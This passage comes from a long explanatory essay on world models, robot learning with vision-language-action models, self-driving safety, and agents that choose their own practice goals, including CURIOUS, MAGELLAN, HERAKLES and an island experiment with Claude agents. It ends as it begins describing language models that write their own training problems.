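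Hafner's system also predicts in a compressed space, so the disagreement with LeCun is about what the encoding has to keep. Dreamer 4 must be able to rebuild the picture from its encoding, which also protects it from collapse, since a picture can't be rebuilt from all zeros. A JEPA encoder may drop whatever it can't predict. That saves effort, but what to keep has to be settled before the task is known. A thin film of water changes very few pixels, but a robot about to step on it needs to detect it. Randall Balestriero, who has worked with LeCun on these models, says the biggest unknown is how to tell whether the extracted information is useful.

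A JEPA predictor like Meta's also makes only one prediction for each action. If a glass might land upright or smash, the two outcomes need different encodings, and the prediction can again fall between them. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) mentions a probabilistic version that could represent both, though researchers have studied it only in theory and on toy problems.

AMI Labs has shown little in public. In September 2026 Michael Rabbat, one of its vice-presidents, said it was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). The company has explored manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors with partners. The best robot evidence for LeCun's approach therefore still comes from Meta, his former employer.

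### The taxi study

A system can also learn a world model without being designed to. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) distinguishes explicit world models, which an agent can run forward to see what an action would do, from implicit ones, which are regularities encoded in a network's weights. Richens and colleagues prove that a sufficiently general agent must have at least an implicit world model. Experiments are needed to determine whether a particular language model has one.

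In a 2024 study that 蒋 describes, researchers trained a language model on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The model gave sensible routes but did badly when the researchers forced it to make detours.

A model can produce good routes even if its internal map is wrong. If nearly every recorded trip between two neighbourhoods uses the same avenue, a model can learn which turn usually follows which without learning how the streets connect. When the avenue is closed, it can reliably find a detour only if it has learned where the side streets lead. This fits the theorem, because an agent that can't handle a detour isn't general in the required sense. Ordinary success rates are therefore a poor test for a hidden world model, and a tester should push the system off its usual paths.

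The result applies less to today's chatbots. The taxi model learned the city from directions alone, whereas a general-purpose model has also been trained on descriptions of the streets and a great deal of code. It can write down the street network and run a route-finding program on it, much as GPT-6 Astra has written symbolic models of unfamiliar games. Its hidden map of the city may still be poor, but it would depend on that map less.

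LeCun and Balestriero published another comparison on 29 October 2026. According to Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*, they found that a small model with good training data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. That counts against the idea that size matters most, but it doesn't show that language models can't form such a picture, or that the picture they form has stopped improving.

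### A term for whatever is missing

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, objects that "world model" has come to stand for everything that separates current AI from general AI. She thinks nobody has established what such a model should represent, or whether representing physical reality would produce the flexible intelligence that people hope for. She expects real benefits from compressed models that a system can run forward, though. She names metacognition, a system's knowledge of what it does and doesn't know, as one thing current AI lacks, and thinks a world model might or might not help with it, depending on the design.

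Li and LeCun, who both build world models, partly agree with Mitchell. Li calls the term one of the "most overloaded" in AI, and LeCun calls it a buzzword, according to ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026). LeCun defines a world model more narrowly than most, as one that lets an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions". V-JEPA 2-AC and Dreamer 4 meet that definition, but a generator of 3D scenes doesn't obviously meet it, and the taxi model fails it when a road closes. This definition weakens Mitchell's complaint, though her doubt about whether such models lead to general intelligence remains. Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, shares that doubt. He thinks people switch between many models, including models of other minds, and doubts that scaling up a single model learned from video would reproduce them.

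### Language models after LeCun's objections

LeCun made several claims about language models that have been tested in 2026. He told Manyika that a pure language model doesn't search for solutions, and that systems which generate many answers and pick the best use a very primitive kind of search. He wants the search to happen in an abstract continuous space instead of in words. He also thinks training can't cover the endless variety of questions, so a model that seems brilliant will suddenly talk nonsense when a question takes an unfamiliar form.

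Yet the agents that proved the Navier–Stokes result worked in text and code, as did Claude on the Riemann hypothesis. Writing out attempts, checking them and trying again has now settled problems that people had worked on for generations, though the method may be primitive. In the repair experiments by Chen and colleagues, the best agents could often, though far from reliably, diagnose invented systems whose workings they could not have learned from text. This counts against the point about unfamiliar questions.

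The mathematical proofs don't bear on LeCun's main claim, which was always about the physical world, where checking is slow and mistakes can cause damage. He had already noted that a system can run and check programs and proofs. Robot policies built on language models now challenge his claim because they need no explicit world model. In Meta's own trials, these policies were worse at grasping and lifting but better at putting an object where it belonged.

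## Robots and the skills of the physical world

The π models in Meta's trials come from Physical Intelligence, a start-up that builds general-purpose models for robots. The company's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) points out that language models can solve Olympiad problems but can't write the answer down with a pencil. The roboticist Hans Moravec described this pattern in 1988, when he wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was hard or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement.

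Moravec's paradox also appears within robotics. Humanoid robots do backflips, but many still struggle to climb stairs or pick up a glass of water, according to speakers at a conference covered by Fortune (2025). A backflip involves little besides the robot's own body and a flat floor, and engineers can model both precisely. Picking up a glass of water adds an unfamiliar object, a liquid that sloshes and a grip that must be neither too tight nor too loose. Martial Hebert, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, says in ABC News' *Top developers are pivoting from chatbots to physical AI* (2026) that picking up a coffee mug is much more complex than predicting the next word.

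The usual explanation for Moravec's paradox is that evolution tuned brains for movement over millions of years but hardly prepared them for algebra. People therefore find movement easy and underestimate how hard it is. Physical Intelligence adds that the paradox comes largely from a shortage of data. Machines learn well from what people have recorded in bulk, and people have recorded far more sentences and pictures than movements.

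Advocates of embodiment expect models trained on text and pictures to lack physical skills until they get physical experience. Some also expect physical experience to improve a model's reasoning about everything else, which would be a much better reason to prioritize work on robots.

### From camera images to motor commands

Much of the recent progress comes from vision-language-action models. Engineers take a network already trained on text and images from the web and train it further to produce movements. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes one such model with about 5 billion weights.

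Suppose somebody tells a robot to wipe up a spill. Two or three times a second, the model receives the instruction, the positions of the robot's joints, and pictures from up to four cameras, including one on each wrist. It also receives a few earlier frames so that it can keep track of what just happened. A pretrained vision-language model with 4 billion weights interprets these inputs, using what it learned from the web about sponges and spills. A smaller network, the action expert, then produces an action chunk, a list of the next 50 target positions, which covers one second of movement on most of the robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 targets while the model works on the next chunk, and a simple conventional controller turns each target into motor commands.

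For longer tasks, another model breaks "clean the kitchen" into steps such as "open the fridge door". An image generator can also draw how the scene should look a few seconds later, which gives the action expert details missing from the written step, such as where to grip the handle.

Averaging over the training data fails for movements, just as it did for pictures of a sliding glass shard. If a glass stands between the robot's hand and the spill, half the people may have gone 10 cm to its left and half 10 cm to its right, and the average path runs straight into the glass. The expert therefore samples one possible movement, using a method called flow matching. Training takes a recorded movement a and mixes it with random noise ε in some proportion t between 0 and 1:

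x = t·a + (1 − t)·ε

The network v sees the mixture x and learns to predict the direction from the noise to the movement, by minimising

‖v(x, t, context) − (a − ε)‖²

where the context is the pictures, joint positions and instruction. To act, the software draws fresh noise and follows the predicted direction in five steps. With the glass, if the noise has a standard deviation of 1 cm, a perfectly trained network turns a starting value of 0.5 cm to the right into a path 10 cm to the right. A starting value of 0.5 cm to the left ends up 10 cm to the left.

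### Recording movements

The recordings mostly come from teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot from a distance. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, a roboticist, on the usual method. The operator either moves a duplicate that the robot imitates or uses a virtual-reality headset and hand controllers. The operator repeats a 10-to-30-second activity hundreds of times, and a network learns to mimic the recordings.

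Language models learn from text that people wrote for other purposes. Everyday tasks such as washing up don't produce records of joint positions, so collecting an hour of teleoperated data takes an hour of work by an operator and a robot. Robots can also learn by trial and error, but Oh points out that real-world trials can be slow, costly or unsafe. RoboJEPA's recorded actions last 6,692 hours. A person reading at an ordinary speed for that long would get through about 100 million words, a tiny fraction of a language model's training text.

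Robots also need much more data as the range of conditions widens. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson says that a robot may fail if the table, lighting or sock changes, and that each step towards generality seems to take about ten times as much data. If nine hours of recordings are enough for one sock on one table, two such steps would take 900 hours, or more than five months of full-time work for one operator.

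Engineers can ease the shortage by using recordings they would normally throw away. π₀.₇ was also trained on clumsy demonstrations, failures, attempts by earlier models and videos that people filmed from their own viewpoint. Labels on the robot recordings give the speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When the robot is running, its prompt specifies quality 5 and no mistakes.

Ai and colleagues tested the labels by training eight models on laundry folding, using the best 30%, 50%, 80% or all of the recordings, with and without labels. The models with labels kept improving as recordings were added, even though the average quality fell, whereas adding poorer recordings could make a model without labels worse. In another test, removing the 20% of the robot data with the most varied tasks hurt performance on unfamiliar chores much more than removing a random 20%, so at this scale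 variety matters as well as quantity.

### Unfamiliar kitchens and unfamiliar arms

In April 2025, robots running Physical Intelligence's π₀.₅ model tidied kitchens and bedrooms that were not in its training data, although the company called the model "far from perfect". That September, Holson published a list of 15 chores for humanoid robots to attempt, all easy for people, such as opening a door, spreading peanut butter and turning a key in a lock. Holson expected it to take a year or more for robots to do the hardest ones. Within about three months, Physical Intelligence had completed 11 of the 15 with its own non-humanoid robots.

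Most of these chores needed less than nine hours of new recordings, but the robots succeeded only 52% of the time on average. Physical Intelligence also gave the same recordings to a vision-language model with no earlier robot training. Its general knowledge of objects was not enough for it to learn the physical skills. It never completed a chore and got 9% of the way through on average, compared with 72% for the model with earlier robot training.

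π₀.₇, from April 2026, needed no extra training for each chore. It followed sequences of three to six instructions in four unfamiliar kitchens and two unfamiliar bedrooms, including instructions to clean up spills. It also transferred skills to a different body. Ai and colleagues had recorded laundry folding mostly on small, light arms, then asked the model to fold shirts with a pair of large industrial arms that had never done laundry. The model changed its technique and gripped the cloth from directly above, which suits the larger arms better than the tilted grip in the recordings. Ten expert operators, who had also never folded shirts with those arms, did about equally well.

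| System and task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Physical Intelligence's Olympics robots, December 2025 | 52% on average |
| π₀.₇, tasks in its training data | often above 90% |
| π₀.₇, new tasks or new pairings of task and robot | 60% to 80% |
| π₀.₇, folding shirts with unfamiliar arms | 80% |
| Expert operators, folding shirts with the same arms | 80.6% |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, removing a light bulb | 92% |

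The table doesn't rank the systems, because the rows involve different tasks and the developers ran their own tests. The label "new" is also uncertain. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that their data contain so many scenes that they can't be sure which skills never appeared there in some form.

π₀.₇ still fails at long, unfamiliar tasks when it gets only a single instruction. To cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, for example, it needs a person to talk it through steps such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer". Researchers can then use those spoken steps to train a second model to give the instructions, without recording any new arm movements. With the second model, the robot does the whole task on its own about as well as it did with the person's help.

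Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, announced in July 2026, controls a whole humanoid with one model, from walking and crouching to using both hands (Parada, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, 2026). It reportedly removes light bulbs with a 92% success rate (观点新媒体, *谷歌DeepMind推出Gemini Robotics 2 实现全身控制拆灯泡成功率92%*, 2026), but Constantin writes that its dexterity still lags (*Google DeepMind’s Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids*, 2026). DeepMind followed it in November with Gemini Robotics 2.5, which is intended to improve dexterity, reliability and speed of learning (InfoQ, *DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 Aims to Make Robots Safer, More Dexterous*, 2026).

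A success rate that looks good in a paper can be too low for a home. A robot that does ten chores a day and succeeds at each 90% of the time will complete them all about one day in three. At 70%, it will do so about one day in 35. Wang Xingxing, founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, called weak generalisation the biggest bottleneck for such robots, according to 文汇报's *李飞飞、杨立昆纷纷入局，AI“下一个必争之地”会诞生人类智能吗？* (2026).

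Commercial use has begun in narrower settings. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a driverless wheel loader that fills dump trucks in Utah, and a robot that learned to smooth metal parts after its makers had worked with the model for four days. Developers record demonstrations, train, test, and use the failures to choose what to record next. One of Physical Intelligence's partners had reported in February that speed and reliability improved with each generation of the models. *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company itself had no revenue as of October.

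### Whether cameras can replace touch

Brooks argued in 2025 that video can't teach a robot to use its hands well, because video leaves out touch. He grants that learning from large datasets transformed speech recognition, image labelling and language, and that language models succeeded without the grounding in the world that researchers had expected them to need. But in each case, he says, people had already found good ways to capture the signal. Telephone companies had worked out which parts of a sound a listener needs, cameras kept neighbouring points of a scene together, and writing had divided language into pieces. No comparable technology records touch, transmits it or plays it back.

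People depend heavily on touch. A hand has about 17,000 pressure receptors, about 1,000 of them at each fingertip. In a demonstration from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman took seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long. Brooks expects more than ten years to pass before anybody profits from humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity.

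Holson had assumed much the same, and thought that turning a key or spreading peanut butter would need a sense of force. Physical Intelligence's robots did both with cameras alone. A camera on the wrist can show the rubber fingertips squashing and the knife pressing into the bread. If a fingertip compresses by a known amount for each unit of force, the force can be calculated from how far the fingertip has compressed in the image.

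This is good evidence that robots can do some delicate tasks without touch sensors. It doesn't settle whether cameras are enough for human dexterity, since the robots failed about half the time and had simple two-fingered grippers. A camera can't see a key at the bottom of a pocket, and it may miss the faint vibrations that tell a person when a wet glass is starting to slip. The match demonstration is also weaker support for Brooks than it first seems, because the woman did light the match. Losing the feeling in her fingertips slowed her down, though she could still feel with the rest of her hand.

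Brooks was mainly criticising companies that planned to train robots on videos of people, whereas Physical Intelligence relied on recordings from robots, which include the movement commands. In December 2025, however, Physical Intelligence reported that skills begin to transfer from human videos to robots as its models scale. Holson has since set harder tasks in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, such as helping a person carry a coffee table through a door. Seeing its fingertips squash may help a robot less with that task, because it has to respond to the table's weight and the pull of the person at the other end.

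### Driving

Driving is the physical skill that AI has used most in public. It avoids the problem of touch, because the car should touch only the road. Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in November. The analysis is the company's own and depends on which drivers count as comparable, but no household robot has a record remotely as long.

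On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, but its cars kept running on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week.

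A system can be much safer than people on average and still do something that hardly any person would do. Most people who had never met such a closure would guess why the police were blocking the road. The system may therefore have failed less at controlling the car than at understanding an unusual scene, which hundreds of millions of miles of driving had not reliably taught it to do. Progress was also slow. Waymo was driving on public roads in 2009, but Holson couldn't buy a ride until 2024. Holson now thinks useful home robots are at least six years away, having previously said fifteen.

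### Gains beyond physical tasks

Physical Intelligence's experiments show that experience with some physical tasks helps with others. They don't show that robot training makes a model better at mathematics or at planning a budget. That broader benefit would make robot training a priority even for people who don't care about housework. The experiments also show that general knowledge helps robots. Ai and colleagues trained π₀.₇ on data in which robots moved food from the fridge to the microwave but never the reverse. When they asked for the reverse, π₀.₇ relied on pictures of the goal generated by an image model that had learned about the world from the web.

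The experiments on π₀.₇ score robots on physical tasks, so they can't show whether robot training improved the model at anything else. The model's design also limits one way that could happen, because the action expert's errors don't change the weights of the vision-language model. The vision-language model instead learns about movement by predicting actions written as tokens. The stated aim of an earlier Physical Intelligence method was to preserve knowledge from the web during robot training, which suggests that engineers worry about losing it.

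In the closest comparison, which Chalmers cites, image input made little difference to GPT-4's exam scores, but this concerns seeing rather than acting.

A direct test would train one copy of a model on robot recordings and another on the same amount of extra text and video, then compare them on tasks that involve no robot, such as exams or the broken systems in ACED. A clear win for the robot-trained copy on ACED would greatly strengthen the case for a body, because it would mean that the model had learned something general about finding causes from handling real objects. Researchers would still need to check whether practising experiments in software gives the same gain more cheaply. Without a result of that kind, the robot evidence is a good reason to give physical training to a model that has to do physical work, but a poor reason to expect that training to improve unrelated skills such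 as algebra.

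## Agents trained to choose their own goals

Physical Intelligence's robots learn the chores that the company's staff choose to record. Children also learn many things that nobody chose for them. A toddler may spend a morning fitting lids onto pans, get good at it and move on to something harder. Some researchers think general AI will have to learn in a similar way, because no designer could list in advance everything it should be able to do.

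### Final goals, subgoals and inferred goals

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and a subgoal because it serves another goal. An inferred goal is set by someone who hasn't stated it, so the agent has to work it out, as a player does in a game without instructions.

AI systems already choose subgoals, as when an agent repairing a program decides which test to run next. *CURIOUS* (Colas, Fournier and colleagues, 2018) points out that even systems with a separate component for choosing subgoals usually serve a higher goal set by an engineer. In this research agenda, the missing ability is choosing final goals. This is a stronger requirement than Sutton's, which is that an AI system have a goal, as a chess program built to win already does.

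Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, survey autotelic agents, which set their own goals. These agents vary in how independent they are. Of the 27 systems the survey classifies, 12 choose among goals that people defined and use tests of success that people wrote. Only six learn both the goals and the tests.

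Even those six choose goals by a designer's rule, such as preferring goals unlike earlier ones. Their goals can all be seen as subgoals of the designer's aim, which is to learn as much as possible, but they may still be the agents' own. Evolution gave people their curiosity, and we still regard a child's projects as the child's own. Experiments can test the more modest claim that an agent learns more if nobody tells it which skills to practise.

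### Rewarding surprise and rewarding progress

The idea of training agents to choose their own goals grew out of research on curiosity. In the early 1990s the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding a learning machine for encountering things that its model of the world predicted badly. This helps when ordinary rewards are rare. For example, a program playing a video game may have to explore many rooms before it scores a point, and rewarding it for surprise encourages it to keep exploring.

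Rewarding surprise alone fails when something is unpredictable by nature. Suppose the household robot can watch a running tap or a screen of random black and white dots. Each dot is equally likely to be black or white, so the robot's prediction error stays at 1 bit per dot however long it watches. Its error on the tap might also start at 1 bit per observation, but fall to 0.1 bits after an hour. A robot rewarded for surprise will end up in front of the screen and stay there. If it is rewarded for the fall in its error, it gets 0.9 from the tap and nothing from the screen. Once its error on the tap stops falling, neither gives any reward, and the robot looks for something else.

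Schmidhuber had also suggested rewarding an agent for progress, and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan built on the idea in the 2000s. At first, progress meant getting better at prediction. In 2007 they proposed measuring progress in competence instead, meaning how often the agent succeeds at the goals it sets itself.

Goals help an agent explore because most actions achieve nothing. *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning* (Forestier, Mollard and Oudeyer, 2017) gives the example of a wheeled robot and a ball. Most settings of the robot's controller produce a movement that never touches the ball, so a robot that tries settings at random mainly learns that the ball stays put. A robot that aims to move the ball a metre to the left starts from whichever earlier attempt came closest. *Unsupervised Learning of Goal Spaces for Intrinsically Motivated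 Goal Exploration* (2018) describes this as a higher-level form of exploration than in earlier models, because many of those worked with tiny actions and states.

### One round of practice

In this research, a goal g is a pair (z, R), where z is a description of the goal that a network can take as input and R is a function that scores how well the world matches that description. For "push the cube to this spot", z could be the coordinates of the spot. In the CURIOUS algorithm, which controls a simulated robot arm, R is 0 if the cube is within 0.05 units of the spot and −1 otherwise.

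The policy is goal-conditioned, which means that it receives the goal z as well as the current state s:

a = π(s, z)

One network therefore serves every goal, and what it learns about pushing can help with stacking. Training adjusts the policy to raise its average probability of success across all goals.

At the start of each round, the arm's software reads the positions of the cubes and selects a goal, such as pushing a cube 20 cm to the right. The policy then acts, with some random variation so that it tries new things, and the cube ends up 10 cm to the left. Every moment of the attempt scores −1, which gives the learning algorithm almost no information about what to do differently.

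The software therefore relabels the attempt by replacing the target with a place the cube reached. It then recomputes the rewards and stores the attempt as a successful example of pushing a cube 10 cm to the left. CURIOUS does this for 80% of the moments it trains on. It can also switch to another kind of goal, so a failed push may become an example of reaching. Reinforcement learning then updates the policy on these examples, and the agent uses the results of occasional self-tests to update the rule that selects its next goal. A fully autotelic agent would also revise its goal descriptions and its tests.

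Relabelling works only if the agent can score any attempt against any goal afterwards. This is easy when the goal is a cube's position, but not when it is to keep a kitchen in good order.

### Deciding what to practise

In CURIOUS, the agent's competence C at a kind of goal is the share of its last 300 self-tests that it passed. Learning progress is the change from the 300 tests before those:

LP = C(now) − C(before)

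With N kinds of goal, the agent practises kind i with probability

p(i) = ε/N + (1 − ε) · |LP(i)| / (|LP(1)| + … + |LP(N)|)

The first term spreads a share ε of the practice evenly, and the second divides the rest in proportion to progress. Colas and Fournier's group set ε to 0.4. With three kinds of goal, the rule might work out like this:

| Goal | Competence before | Competence now | Progress | Share of practice |
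|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a point | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 13% |
| Push a cube | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 73% |
| Push a cube that is out of reach | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13% |

Pushing the cube within reach gets most of the practice because it is the only skill that is changing. The formula uses the absolute value of the change so that a skill the agent is forgetting also gets more practice. If competence at reaching fell from 0.95 to 0.80, reaching and pushing would each get 43% of the practice.

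An agent that followed a simpler rule, practising whatever succeeds about half the time, could keep calling coin tosses forever without improving. Choosing goals by learning progress mostly avoids this, but progress has to be estimated from samples. With 300 tests in each window, competence at calling coin tosses will typically appear to change by about three percentage points through luck alone. In the table's situation, that would be enough for the agent to spend roughly a tenth of its practice on coin tosses.

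An agent that has made no progress on a goal, such as stacking two cubes, also can't tell whether the goal is impossible or merely too hard for now. The 40% spread evenly across all goals deals with this by returning the agent to each one now and then, but this becomes wasteful when there are thousands of goals and most are impossible.

### Comparisons with designers' goals

Forestier and colleagues ran one of the few such experiments on a real robot. A humanoid torso with one working arm sat in front of two joysticks. The right joystick steered a smaller robot that could hit a tennis ball, and the ball's movement produced light and sound. The left joystick controlled nothing, and eight other objects, such as a lamp and a toy placed out of reach, did not respond to the humanoid's actions. Each goal was a path for one object to follow, and each attempt was a five-second arm movement.

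| How the robot chose what to try | Result over 5,000 attempts |
|---|---|
| Random arm movements | Explored many hand positions but little else |
| Goals for the ball only | No better than random movement |
| A designer's curriculum of seven equal stages, from hand to sound | Good in some trials, poor in others |
| Goals for objects picked at random | Much better, and discovered the light and sound |
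| Goals for objects with the most learning progress | About as good as random picking |

An engineer who only wanted the robot to move the ball might have it practise only with the ball. This failed because a robot that can't move the joystick never moves the ball, so its attempts teach it nothing about the ball. Robots with varied goals discovered the chain of causes by accident. When they aimed at the left joystick, they hit the right one in about 5% of attempts, but they never hit it when they set goals for the hand. When they aimed at the right joystick, they moved the smaller robot about 15% of the time.

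This is decent evidence for practising many goals instead of one, but not for the learning-progress rule, since picking goals at random worked just as well. The experiment was also small, with three trials of each method and one of random movement. The designer's curriculum gave each stage the same time whether or not the robot had learned it, and a designer who waited for the robot to learn each stage would probably have done better.

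CURIOUS compared an agent using the progress rule with an otherwise identical agent that picked kinds of goal at random. Some kinds were impossible because they involved cubes that moved around out of reach. With seven impossible kinds and four possible ones, the random agent spent only 36% of its practice on goals it could learn. The progress rule's advantage grew as the number of impossible kinds rose from zero to seven. But a designer could get much the same benefit by removing the impossible goals.

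The rule did better in another test. Partway through training, Colas and colleagues shifted the position the arm's sensors reported for one cube. The agent using the progress rule needed 43,000 more episodes, or attempts, to regain 95% of its earlier performance, while the random agent needed 78,000. A designer could hardly have prepared a curriculum for this, because nobody knows in advance which sensor will fail.

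### Generated obstacle courses and games

In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019), the training program generated obstacle courses for two-legged walkers in a two-dimensional simulation while training them to cross the courses. A solution to one course could serve as the starting point for solving a harder one. The walkers chose neither the courses nor their goal, which was always to get across. According to *Enhanced POET* (2020), the original version had trouble balancing the invention of new courses with improvement on existing ones.

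DeepMind's XLand applied a similar idea to multiplayer games in generated worlds. Its designers defined a few relations, such as being near, seeing or holding something, and the program combined them into goals like "hold the yellow ball and don't stand near the other player". Colas and colleagues describe three filters for choosing training tasks. The agent had to be unlikely to score highly already, which removed tasks that were too easy. It had to be likely to beat a fixed comparison policy, which removed tasks that were too hard. The comparison policy also had to do badly, which removed tasks that almost any behaviour would solve.

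XLand and POET automated the order and variety of training tasks. They are weaker evidence that agents can choose their own final goals, because researchers had already written the vocabulary for every possible goal in XLand and had fixed crossing the course as the single aim in POET.

### Goals in words

Agents that describe goals in language can set a wider range of them. Most agents in the survey can only set goals that resemble outcomes they have already encountered. An algorithm called IMAGINE recombines parts of phrases it knows, so it can try to grow a blue plant after learning about growing things and about blue things. The number of possible goals becomes enormous, and measuring progress on each one takes a lot of computation.

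*MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) trains a small language model that uses the wording of a goal to predict how well the agent can achieve it. When the agent gets better at growing one animal, the model also raises its estimate for similar animals. The software keeps old copies of the model's weights and measures progress as the difference between the new and old predictions, without extra tests.

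The trial took place in a text world called Little-Zoo, where an agent needs water to grow a plant, a plant to grow a herbivore, and a herbivore to grow a carnivore. Of the 25,000 goals in Little-Zoo, 80% were impossible because something was missing from the scene, and only about 25 involved growing a carnivore. Testing every goal once would have used 25,000 of the 500,000 episodes in the training run.

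MAGELLAN was the only method without help from experts that reached 90% success on every category of goal. It also predicted competence on unseen goals with an average error of 0.11, compared with 0.53 for a method that tracked each goal separately. But an agent that used categories drawn up by experts learned faster. When exploring at random, that agent picked a category first, so it chose an impossible goal about one time in five, compared with about four in five for MAGELLAN. So in a world that designers understand, their knowledge still worked better than what MAGELLAN learned, though MAGELLAN came close. Gaven and colleagues advise against generalising their findings to real-world settings.

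*HERAKLES* (Carta, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) addresses a later stage of the problem, when goals take too many steps to learn from scratch. A language model with 7 billion weights breaks a goal into steps, choosing mostly ones that a much smaller network can already do. The small network carries them out, then trains on the whole successful sequence until it can perform the goal as a single step. For instance, once the agent can reliably make a wooden pickaxe, "make wood pickaxe" becomes one step in a plan to collect stone.

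The test used a version of Crafter, a two-dimensional game resembling Minecraft, with 17 goals and no monsters or hunger. The score is a kind of geometric average of the success rates, so an agent that never achieves the hard goals scores low. An agent that always achieved 8 of the goals and never the others would score about 8, and one that always achieved 13 would score about 33.

| Method | Score after 250,000 steps | "Collect wood" | "Collect 4 woods" (not in training) |
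|---|---|---|---|
| HERAKLES | 39.1 | 92% | 91% |
| BOSS, a fixed language model chaining pre-trained skills | 27.6 | 88% | 55% |
| POAD, a language model choosing every basic action | 23.6 | 80% | 7% |
| FuN, which sets subgoals as lists of numbers | 7.8 | 73% | 8% |

The results support reusing skills. They don't show whether agents should choose their own goals, because people supplied the 17 goals and all four methods used MAGELLAN's rule to choose among them. The comparison would have tested that question if it had included a version of HERAKLES that practised the goals in an order set by a designer.

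### Thirty hours on an island

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) instead used general-purpose models that had not been trained to choose their own goals. They put thirteen agents running Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated island with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Each agent had thirty hours and no task, only a file describing it as curious and easily bored. The island reset every hour, but the agents kept their notes.

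The agents built towers, spelled names in cubes, bowled with the rock, and tested whether a block flies higher when thrown in mid-jump. Afterwards they generally beat newcomers on four measurable tasks, such as building the tallest tower in a fixed time. The models' weights never changed, so the improvement came from the agents' notes. Cloos and colleagues found that deleting a note about a technique made the agent worse at the task that needed it, while deleting a false belief made it better.

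The newcomers had spent no time on the island, so the experiment shows only that thirty hours of self-directed activity is better than none. Thirty hours of assigned practice might have been better. One agent spent most of its time laying out shapes on the ground, never climbed onto a raised platform, and missed a jumping technique that the other twelve recorded. Still, the experiment weakens the claim that language models can't generate goals, since a short prompt was enough to produce a wide variety of them. Models may seldom generate goals mainly because developers train and deploy them to do what users ask.

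### Why most of this happens in simulation

Practice is slow in the real world. The joystick robot took about ten hours to make 5,000 attempts. The simulated arm in CURIOUS needed roughly 250,000 episodes to learn its four possible kinds of goal, which would take a real robot about three weeks of nonstop practice at the same pace. The CURIOUS study ran about 130 trials, and at that length they would take one robot more than seven years.

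A simulator also gives the exact position of every cube, so it is easy to check whether any goal has been met. Forestier's group had to put sensors on the joysticks and track the ball with a camera, and assumed that the robot could perceive each object's path. For a household robot, checking that the floor is dry is itself a hard perception problem, and if the check is wrong, the robot will practise the wrong thing.

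Learning progress also doesn't distinguish useful skills from harmful ones. In a simulation the worst outcome is a reset, but a real robot could keep throwing glasses across the kitchen because it was improving quickly at it. Its owner would want to forbid that, along with experiments on the gas cooker, and each rule would mean that a person was choosing some of the robot's goals.

It is also hard to tell whether an open-ended learner is doing well. Colas and Karch's survey suggests counting the kinds of interaction an agent discovers, testing it on goals held out of its training, or measuring how quickly it learns a task that people set later. It adds that people may have to judge whether the behaviour is interesting. A company selling a laundry-folding robot can simply check whether the laundry is folded, and has little reason to pay for weeks of undirected play. Practice in code or mathematics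 avoids most of these problems, because attempts take little time and break nothing, and a program can often check the result.

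## Language models that set their own tasks

Practice in code and mathematics takes few resources, but somebody has to write many problems at the right level of difficulty. Since 2025, several groups have had language models write the problems.

### Running out of human data

David Silver, who led the work on DeepMind's champion Go programs, and Sutton argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that developers have already used, or will soon have used, most of the human data good enough to improve a strong agent. They add that even an unlimited supply would not contain a theorem nobody has proved or a material nobody has made. Synthetic data from a fixed recipe soon stops helping because a strong agent outgrows it, so the data have to improve as the agent does. They expect the data an agent generates by acting and observing the results to improve in this way. Their example is AlphaProof,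 which started from about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more.

Silver and Sutton also object to rewards based on an expert's opinion of an untested answer. An expert who rates cake recipes by reading them will never reward a good recipe that looks wrong on paper, but someone who tastes the cake can. Silver and Sutton call a reward based on the taste "grounded" because it measures a consequence of following the recipe.

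None of this requires agents that choose their own final goals. In the essay's main example, the agent generates its own experience, but the user sets the goal by asking for help getting fitter. A network turns that request into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps, which is later corrected based on the user's satisfaction.

The claim about supply has held up less well than the claim about discovery. Silver and Sutton wrote that progress from human data alone was demonstrably slowing, yet OpenAI's pretraining loss has since fallen much faster than before. The proofs of 2026 did go beyond what people had written, and the models behind them had learned partly from their own attempts, though they had learned from human text first. The evidence therefore supports adding experience to human data, which is a weaker claim than the essay's prediction that experience will eventually dwarf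 human data.

### One model, two roles

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) used rewards to train a language model without any human-written problems. The model both proposes coding tasks and solves them, and a Python interpreter checks the results.

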